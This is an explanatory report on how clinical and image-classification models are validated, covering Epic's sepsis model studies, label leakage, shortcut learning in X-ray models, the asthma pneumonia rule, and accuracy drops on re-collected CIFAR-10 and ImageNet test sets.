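In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published results for 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met the CDC's surveillance criteria or contained both a sepsis diagnosis code and clinical signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis.

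The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Clinicians had already treated many of those 843 patients promptly. Only 183 patients with sepsis had an alert but did not receive timely antibiotics, and these are the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped. That is one patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

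Epic criticised the findings in news coverage and correspondence, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but he considers a definition of sepsis based only on billing codes imprecise and of little clinical use.

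Studies elsewhere suggest that the definition of sepsis strongly affects the model's measured accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study that used diagnosis codes and obtained an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. But *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which had a co-author who worked for Epic, also used diagnosis codes, at five Colorado hospitals, and obtained only 0.73. Epic's choice of definition therefore probably explains much, but not all, of the gap between its results and Michigan's.

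The definition of sepsis also affects the PPV by changing the prevalence. Bennett and colleagues found a PPV of 0.44 at a threshold of 5, far above Michigan's 0.12, but 18% of the Colorado hospitalisations had a sepsis code. Their other figures imply a specificity of about 0.81. With the same sensitivity and specificity but Michigan's prevalence of 7%, the PPV would have been about 0.2. Most of the difference between the two PPVs could therefore come from the share of patients counted as having sepsis.

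### Label leakage: three results from one model

Label leakage is the use of inputs that already reflect the outcome or someone's recognition of it. It differs slightly from the leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued, in which the test includes information that users would not have. An antibiotic order is in the record when Epic's software calculates the score, but by then a doctor has already begun to act, so an alert adds little.

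Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered at Michigan, using 77,582 hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each hospitalisation up to a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. Their signs that a clinician suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (tests for bacteria in the blood) or lactate tests (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen).

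| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows describe the same model at the same hospital over the same period, so distribution shift cannot explain the differences between them. The PPV in the last row is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis, 4.9%, so flagging patients at random would have worked about as well.

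The first row includes scores calculated after the diagnosis. By then the record contains the treatments and test results that followed from it, so a high score describes the patient's care more than it predicts sepsis. Differences in length of stay probably improve the result in that row too. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others. At three scores an hour, they would have roughly 800 scores instead of 260, and therefore more chances of a high maximum.

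The second cut-off removes scores from after the diagnosis, but keeps those from between a clinician's first suspicion and the diagnosis. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, someone had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. When the third cut-off removes these scores too, the model loses its remaining ability to rank patients. Its 0.62 at the second cut-off is close to the 0.63 from the earlier Michigan study. The university's announcement described that study as excluding scores from after a clinician had intervened, but according to Kamran and colleagues, the study excluded only scores from after the onset of sepsis.

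Leakage explains only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier cut-off also leaves less information of every kind. The median number of orders in the record was 22 at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that lack of data accounted for more than half of the fall in Epic's model and reliance on clinicians' actions for much of the rest.

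The method also puts both models at a disadvantage. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so their highest score came from a short period. Patients who never developed sepsis had no onset time, so their highest score could come from anywhere in a stay of several days. This may partly explain why a simple model based on vital signs did so badly.

The results for individual orders fit the leakage explanation fairly well. Counting only scores from before the first blood culture order reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while counting only those from before the first fluid order left it almost unchanged at 0.61. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. However, Kamran and colleagues point out that doctors usually order tests before treatment, so using only scores from before a test order makes prediction harder for any model. Other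 medical models have relied on process features besides orders.

### Results at other hospitals

The first version also performed unevenly across hospitals. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues tested it on more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022 at nine hospitals in one network. Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital, and the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

Lyons and colleagues found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Since prevalence alone does not change AUROC, the more likely reason is that very sick patients without sepsis resemble patients who have it.

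The link between higher sepsis rates and lower AUROC depends heavily on two hospitals, where about 12% of patients had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.80 across all nine hospitals, but only −0.21 without those two. A hospital with an ordinary sepsis rate could have learned little from that rate about how well the model would work there.

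In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. They counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 7.6%. When they counted sepsis at any time during the encounter, sensitivity rose to about 42% and PPV to 31%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

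These results do not establish whether the alerts help patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff had access to the alerts. The study was randomised, so this is fairly strong evidence that the model's first version could be useful there, perhaps because an alert prompts staff to act sooner on what they already suspect. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite another study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

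A third study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after alerts began. Dutta and colleagues consider the study prone to bias because it identified patients from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases as sepsis.

### The alert surge in spring 2020

The pandemic separately increased the share of patients the model flagged. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. The model flagged 9% of patients a day (953 of 10,159) three weeks before that case and 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, when nurses complained that there were too many.

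The number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients. That alone would raise the share of patients with alerts, but not the total number of alerts, so more patients must have had high scores.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is less clear how many of the extra alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* attributes them to a changed link between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. A sicker mix of patients could also have produced more alerts without changing what a given score meant. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as other patients, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. A general rise in scores would produce more alerts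 while leaving the ranking about as good.

Even correct alerts can be a burden when beds and staff are short. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial sepsis, and those responses might not suit patients with a viral disease.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a research definition based on suspected infection together with organ dysfunction, and let hospitals retrain the model on their own records. The inputs still include medications and procedures.

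In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had retrained and launched the model. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
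| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 also depends much less on clinicians having acted first. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

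The table shows why a hospital cannot rely on another's settings. Emory reached 60% sensitivity with a threshold of 37, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, whose patients were more than three times as likely as MetroHealth's to have sepsis.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model had a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases, so it gave a usable early warning in only about 42% of all cases.

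Dutta and colleagues tested the effect of the definition of sepsis by running version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to staff. Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of encounters had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the CDC's surveillance definition, the figures were 2.0% and 0.85, and under the definition Medicare uses for quality reporting, they were 1.2% and 0.94. The model and the patients were the same each time, so a hospital could correctly report any of the three results.

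Much of the high AUROC comes from patients who are easy to rank. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all encounters. The 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients, so comparing its 0.63 with version 2's 0.89 would exaggerate the improvement.

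Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test and concluded that performance did not fall significantly when they used only scores from before treatment. This held for most orders, but using only scores from before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. The same restriction raised a measure that summarises PPV across all thresholds from 0.24 to 0.38, so it is hard to say whether the model did worse overall.

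No choice of cut-off can completely remove clinicians' influence on the evaluation. Sepsis-3 requires both a culture and antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert might also lead a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues recognise this risk but think it was small in their study, because sepsis rates did not change after the launch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

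### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

Most of these AUROCs use one number per patient, usually the highest score before sepsis or discharge, but nurses and doctors see alerts as they arrive. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluating version 2 once per patient with evaluating each prediction. It used the general model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts.

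The per-patient evaluation used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. The per-prediction evaluation used the highest score from the past two hours, at every hour of the stay, to predict whether sepsis would follow within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62. Positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, so the number of false alerts for every correct one rose from 6 to 24.

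Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method is biased because it uses knowledge of the future. If a patient later develops sepsis, the method leaves out false alerts outside the eight hours before it, though nobody knows in advance which hours those will be. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for false alerts. Kamran and colleagues studied only admitted patients at Michigan. Those without sepsis stayed much longer, so the same kind of comparison could make a model look worse instead of better.

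Other researchers found a smaller gap. Wong and colleagues reported an AUROC per prediction of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both used locally retrained models, which probably helped. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results, so that the concentration of both scores and sepsis cases in the first hours wouldn't raise it.

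Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to interrupt staff less often. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alerts silenced later alerts that would have come shortly before sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, but warn that it does not make them more accurate.

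### What hospitals could have checked before adoption

Hospitals that adopted the first version early had little published evidence about it. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the Michigan researchers wrote that no one had independently validated the model before they did. One public warning came in February 2019, when Bennett and colleagues reported that at hospitals in Colorado, the score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. Staff had therefore often begun to investigate before any alert. The delay was partly due to the hospitals not running the model in their emergency departments, but the finding was a good reason to check the timing elsewhere.

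A hospital could have made that check with its own records, using the scores, the times of antibiotic and test orders, and a definition of sepsis that did not depend on billing. NewYork-Presbyterian took a similar approach when deciding whether to use the first version, and had scores calculated for 85,160 past encounters at eight hospitals. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) uses these data to show that a model with a higher AUROC can be less useful than one with a lower AUROC when staff can respond to only a limited number of alerts. So a hospital would also need to estimate how many alerts its staff could handle.

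Other information was harder to get because the model was proprietary. Epic did not name the three organisations that supplied the training data, so a hospital could not judge how closely their patients resembled its own. Outside researchers could not examine the model freely, and Singh called for more open-source models that anyone could validate. Epic does give its customers a full description of how it developed version 2, but published information remains limited. Wong and colleagues got Epic's internal results, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, from a video meeting with two Epic employees.

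Hospitals kept using version 1 of the model after the Michigan results were published. The Houston hospitals launched it in December 2022, more than a year after those results appeared and shortly after Epic released version 2. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

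## Medical models that relied on hospital-specific cues

The listed inputs to Epic's sepsis model included clinicians' actions, so a careful reader could suspect a problem. An X-ray model's only input is an image, but the image also carries traces of where and how staff took it. Scanners differ in contrast and resolution, hospitals use different styles of "left" and "right" marker, and staff bring portable machines to patients too ill to leave the ward. If these traces correlate with a disease in the training data, a model can score well without detecting the disease.

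A shortcut feature is an input that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Many are process features, which record what the hospital did rather than the patient's condition. Examples include antibiotic orders and the choice of scanner.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays. At hospital A, 900 of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B only 100 do. Only hospital A's scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of every image. A model that predicts pneumonia when the mark is present, and only then, correctly classifies 900 patients at each hospital, so its pooled accuracy is 90%.

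Its AUROC is also high. Draw one patient with pneumonia and one without. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the model ranks them correctly. With probability 0.01 it is the other way round. In the remaining 18% of pairs both patients come from the same hospital and have the same score, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In general, if a is the share of all sick patients who come from hospital A and b is the share of all healthy patients who do,

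AUROC = ½ + (a − b)/2

Within either hospital, every patient has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Internal validation on the pooled images would not reveal this. At a third hospital without the mark, the AUROC would also be 0.5, even though pneumonia had not changed.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested for this effect in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from labelled images. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% at a network in Indiana. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from portable scans of inpatients. Its labelling was also looser, since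 an image counted as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The table gives the AUROC of each model on each set of test images.

| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on pooled images, but no higher than 0.805 within either hospital system. Within each system it performed about as well as the model trained there alone, so the extra data had barely improved its ability to detect pneumonia. Most of the gain came from comparisons between hospitals. At the prevalences above, about 73% of the possible pairs of sick and healthy patients combine a sick patient at Mount Sinai with a healthy one at NIH, and the model must have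 ranked nearly all of those correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

In Indiana the same model scored 0.815, at least as high as the other two models, so pooling had inflated the internal score without obviously making the model worse. The within-hospital scores would have been a much better guide to performance in Indiana than the pooled score. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, though, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

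To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both systems had that rate, the AUROC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUROC rose to 0.899 and Indiana's fell to 0.641. Reversing the two rates gave 0.849 internally and 0.683 in Indiana. The confidence intervals for Indiana overlap, so the evidence that unequal rates make a model worse elsewhere is weaker than the evidence that they inflate the internal score.

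A separate network, trained to identify the source of an image, did so correctly for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped but were not essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

The problem can also occur within one hospital. Another network identified without error whether a scan came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate among portable scans was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The emergency images were also stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected them by hand.

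### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Zech's two main sources each contained patients with and without pneumonia, but in 2020 several research groups took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all their other X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, a researcher quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls this worst-case confounding.

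In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced a design in which the COVID-19 images and the other images came from different sources. The 408 COVID-19 X-rays were mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications, and the other 112,120 images came from NIH. The models did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region and one research team, showed a similar drop when tested on the first dataset. Neither simpler models nor stricter labels closed the gap. Under the stricter labels, a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

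Next, they swapped the markers in one pair of X-rays, one with COVID-19 and one without. The model's log odds of COVID-19 for the COVID-negative image rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This is more direct evidence than the drop in Spain because only the marker had changed.

Some shortcuts can still work in an external test. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which staff had taken the X-ray about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If men test positive more often at every hospital, a model that recognises sex will score above chance at all of them. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the performance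 that remained at new hospitals depended on such cues.

These models probably harmed few patients. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test. At least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. Zech's pneumonia models were also research models, so the imaging studies are mainly evidence that validation results would have misled a buyer.

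### Hip fractures after balancing

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) asked how much of a model's accuracy would remain if patients with and without fractures had similar backgrounds and care. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture, and used 23,557 of them to train and test their models. Their image model had an AUROC of 0.78. They then matched each fracture image in the test set with a non-fracture image from the most similar patient on the recorded variables, and repeated the matching with more variables each time.

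| How they chose the images without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on those plus body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of those plus hospital process variables | 0.52 |

The process variables included the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Together they predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, better than the image model, and adding the image did not improve the predictions. The network could also use the image to identify the scanner model perfectly and the order's priority fairly well (0.79). When these variables no longer distinguished patients with fractures from the others, the image model did no better than chance.

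However, this model was fairly weak. It had only 572 fracture images to learn from, and the researchers had shrunk every image and reduced it to ten numbers. They ran the same test on a model Gale and colleagues had built from Australian emergency department images, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That model had about twice as many training images and a fracture rate four times as high, and it used a detailed crop of the hip joint. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, which made the test easier to pass, but the result suggests that better data and design can prevent much of the reliance on shortcuts.

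### Test times and the asthma rule

In medical records, information about the care process, such as when a test was ordered, can be more predictive than the test result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and tried to predict who would be alive three years later. For each type of laboratory test, they compared how well survival was predicted by the result and by the timing of the order, including the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test. For 174 types of test, the result, the timing or both improved on predictions from age, sex and race. In 118 of those, the timing was more accurate than the result.

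Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient, so the hour of a test reflects their concern. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests to 4 am, a test at that hour would no longer indicate concern, and a model that relied on the hour would face concept shift.

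Researchers can mistake hospital routines for biology. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, one study attributed daily swings in critically ill patients' glucose to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the pattern to staff testing sicker patients more often.

The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that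 used this pattern to decide admissions could have sent high-risk patients home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients because nobody could interpret them. They knew how to correct the asthma problem, which a set of readable rules had exposed, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned, perhaps about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them correct it by changing one weight.

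More held-out data would not have revealed the problem with the asthma rule, because asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care. The rule would probably also have passed external validation at any hospital with the same practice. Its predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual treatment, but the project's aim was to use those predictions to change that treatment.

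Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer, readable model to 14,199 of these patients. Asthma again appeared to lower risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test. Zero usually meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal, so even the laboratory data partly reflected how staff tested patients and recorded results.

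### Checks before deployment

Developers can look for shortcuts before a model reaches patients, but each method has blind spots.

One test for reliance on hospital-specific cues is to train a second model to predict the hospital or scanner from the same inputs. In the studies above, such models were almost always right, so the test rarely rules out such reliance. A positive result is also hard to interpret. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses that information about the hospital can be present in a model's internal features without affecting its diagnoses.

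Scoring the model separately within each site takes little work and removes any benefit from recognising the site. For Zech's pooled model, it would have given AUROCs of 0.805 and 0.733 instead of 0.931. This check misses cues that vary inside a hospital, such as the scanner in the emergency department, and Badgeley's fracture model relied on cues within a single health system. Within-site scoring was impossible for the early COVID-19 datasets, because AUROC needs patients with and without the disease and each source had only one of these groups. This unusually clear warning sign was visible in the list of data sources before training began.

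Balancing the test set can show whether a model depends on particular variables, but only if someone recorded them. Matching on age and sex alone would have made the fracture model look sound. Balancing also discards data. Full matching reduced the test set from 5,970 images to 411.

Masking hides part of each image. If a model still detects a lung disease when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something else. *Mask of truth* (2024) reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays from this method. The AUROC showed no sign of them in eye images used to detect glaucoma, but the paper suggests that shortcuts can be better hidden in these images.

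Developers can also do the reverse and show the model only the lungs. That removes markers and borders, but Zech's results suggest that what remains of the image may still identify the hospital. In a study described in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs and still found bias between databases. People choosing what to mask may also overlook the relevant cue, since networks can use patterns that are not obvious to humans (*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, 2025).

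Editing a suspected cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, shows whether the model uses it, but someone has to suspect the cue first. None of these checks would reliably have caught the asthma rule. Researchers found it by reading the model, and they knew enough medicine to doubt the rule.

### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of scans. They often leave it unchanged and train only a small classifier on the features it produces. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) notes that researchers often propose this as a way to handle differences between sites, but that these differences still measurably shift the features.

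The site-prediction check is even harder to interpret for these models. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site can be predicted from the features of brain MRI networks even before the networks have been trained on any scans. Predicting the site from a pretrained foundation model's features therefore does not show that the model learned to distinguish sites during pretraining. Showing that would require a comparison with an untrained network.

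Removing the site information is possible but risky. One method repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the site and deletes the directions in the feature space that the classifier uses. "Site" in these data covers the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited, so if one centre recruited sicker patients, the deletion may also remove signs of illness. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* likewise says that forcing a model to ignore the hospital can remove a shortcut, a legitimate medical difference, or both. Removing site information could not work in the worst-case COVID-19 datasets, because the source and the diagnosis matched exactly.

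Deleting scanner information may not be enough. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (2026) attributes the failure of brain MRI foundation models on new datasets to their encoding image content differently from one dataset to another. The liver study therefore separately measures how much scanner information the features contain and how well the model performs on each scanner when that scanner is left out of training. The second measurement is closer to what a hospital with a different scanner needs to know.

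Models that answer written questions about medical images have a related weakness. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) compared matched images with and without the lesion and found that the models often gave the same answer for both. Those answers cannot have depended on the lesion, even if they were correct for the original image.

### Local cues at a single site

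Relying on local cues is sometimes appropriate. If a hospital builds a model for its own use, and patients scanned on the intensive care machine do have more pneumonia, the model should give those patients a higher probability of it. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a fully autonomous system can benefit from patient and process variables. Agniel and colleagues argue that the timing of tests is useful information if analysts model it explicitly. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model suitable for an insurer estimating deaths under existing care, even with the asthma pattern left in, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

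The argument depends on the cue keeping its meaning, which can change when a hospital replaces a scanner or moves a ward. The argument is also weaker when a doctor makes the final decision. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen may adjust the model's score for the fall, unaware that the score already reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together and 0.79 for the patient data alone, so double counting reduced performance somewhat, but the image model still helped.

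A local cue can also work well on average but fail for the patients who most need a diagnosis. Many of the NIH X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show the chest tube used to treat it. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube and then miss a collapsed lung in an untreated emergency patient. Badgeley and colleagues suggest supplying patient and process variables as separate inputs, so that a doctor can see how much of a prediction comes from the image and adjust the part that comes from the other variables.

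## Accuracy drops on re-collected image benchmarks

The X-ray models in the previous section lost accuracy at hospitals with different scanners and patients. In 2018 and 2019, researchers based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley tested ordinary image classifiers on a much smaller change in data. They collected new pictures from the same sources as two famous test sets and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by as much as 15 percentage points, even though objects such as cats and keyboards had not changed in appearance.

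### A decade of testing on the same images

A benchmark is a public dataset that researchers use to compare models. CIFAR-10, released in 2009, contains 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The test set is 10,000 of these images. The standard version of ImageNet, from 2012, covers 1,000 classes and has 1.2 million training images. Most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, so in practice these serve as the test set.

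By 2018, researchers had been competing on these images for almost ten years. They often adjusted a model's settings until its test score improved, and later papers built on the designs that had scored best. The models therefore depended on the test images, which violates one of the conditions for trusting a held-out score. Researchers commonly feared that part of the reported progress would disappear on other images.

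Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). A model's error could be higher on the new images because of sampling error or distribution shift, as with any new data. Reusing the old test set adds a third possible cause, the adaptivity gap, which is the amount by which the measured error on the old images understates the expected error on images like them. Sampling error is small with 10,000 new images, but the adaptivity gap is much harder to separate from distribution shift because new images never come from exactly the same distribution as the old ones. A second test set, drawn at the same time as the first and kept hidden, would have solved this problem, but Recht and colleagues knew of none for either benchmark.

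### Rebuilding the test sets

Paid students picked the images in CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 search keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and listed the 25 most common keywords for each class. Class names alone were too broad a guide, since the most common keyword for "airplane" was "stealth bomber". One author then followed the students' instruction sheet to pick about 9,000 candidates, and a second author removed unclear images. From the rest they drew about 2,000 images for the new test set in the original keyword proportions, leaving out near-copies of CIFAR-10 images.

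For the new ImageNet test set, the researchers downloaded 208,145 candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw 48 images at a time and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it for its class. It is high for a clear photograph of an elephant and low for a picture whose object is hard to make out.

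Each set of 48 also included some of the old ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure old and new images on the same scale. For each class, they sorted the old images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. They checked every image by hand and ran no models on the test set until it was final.

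### Lower scores in almost the same order

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows some examples.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
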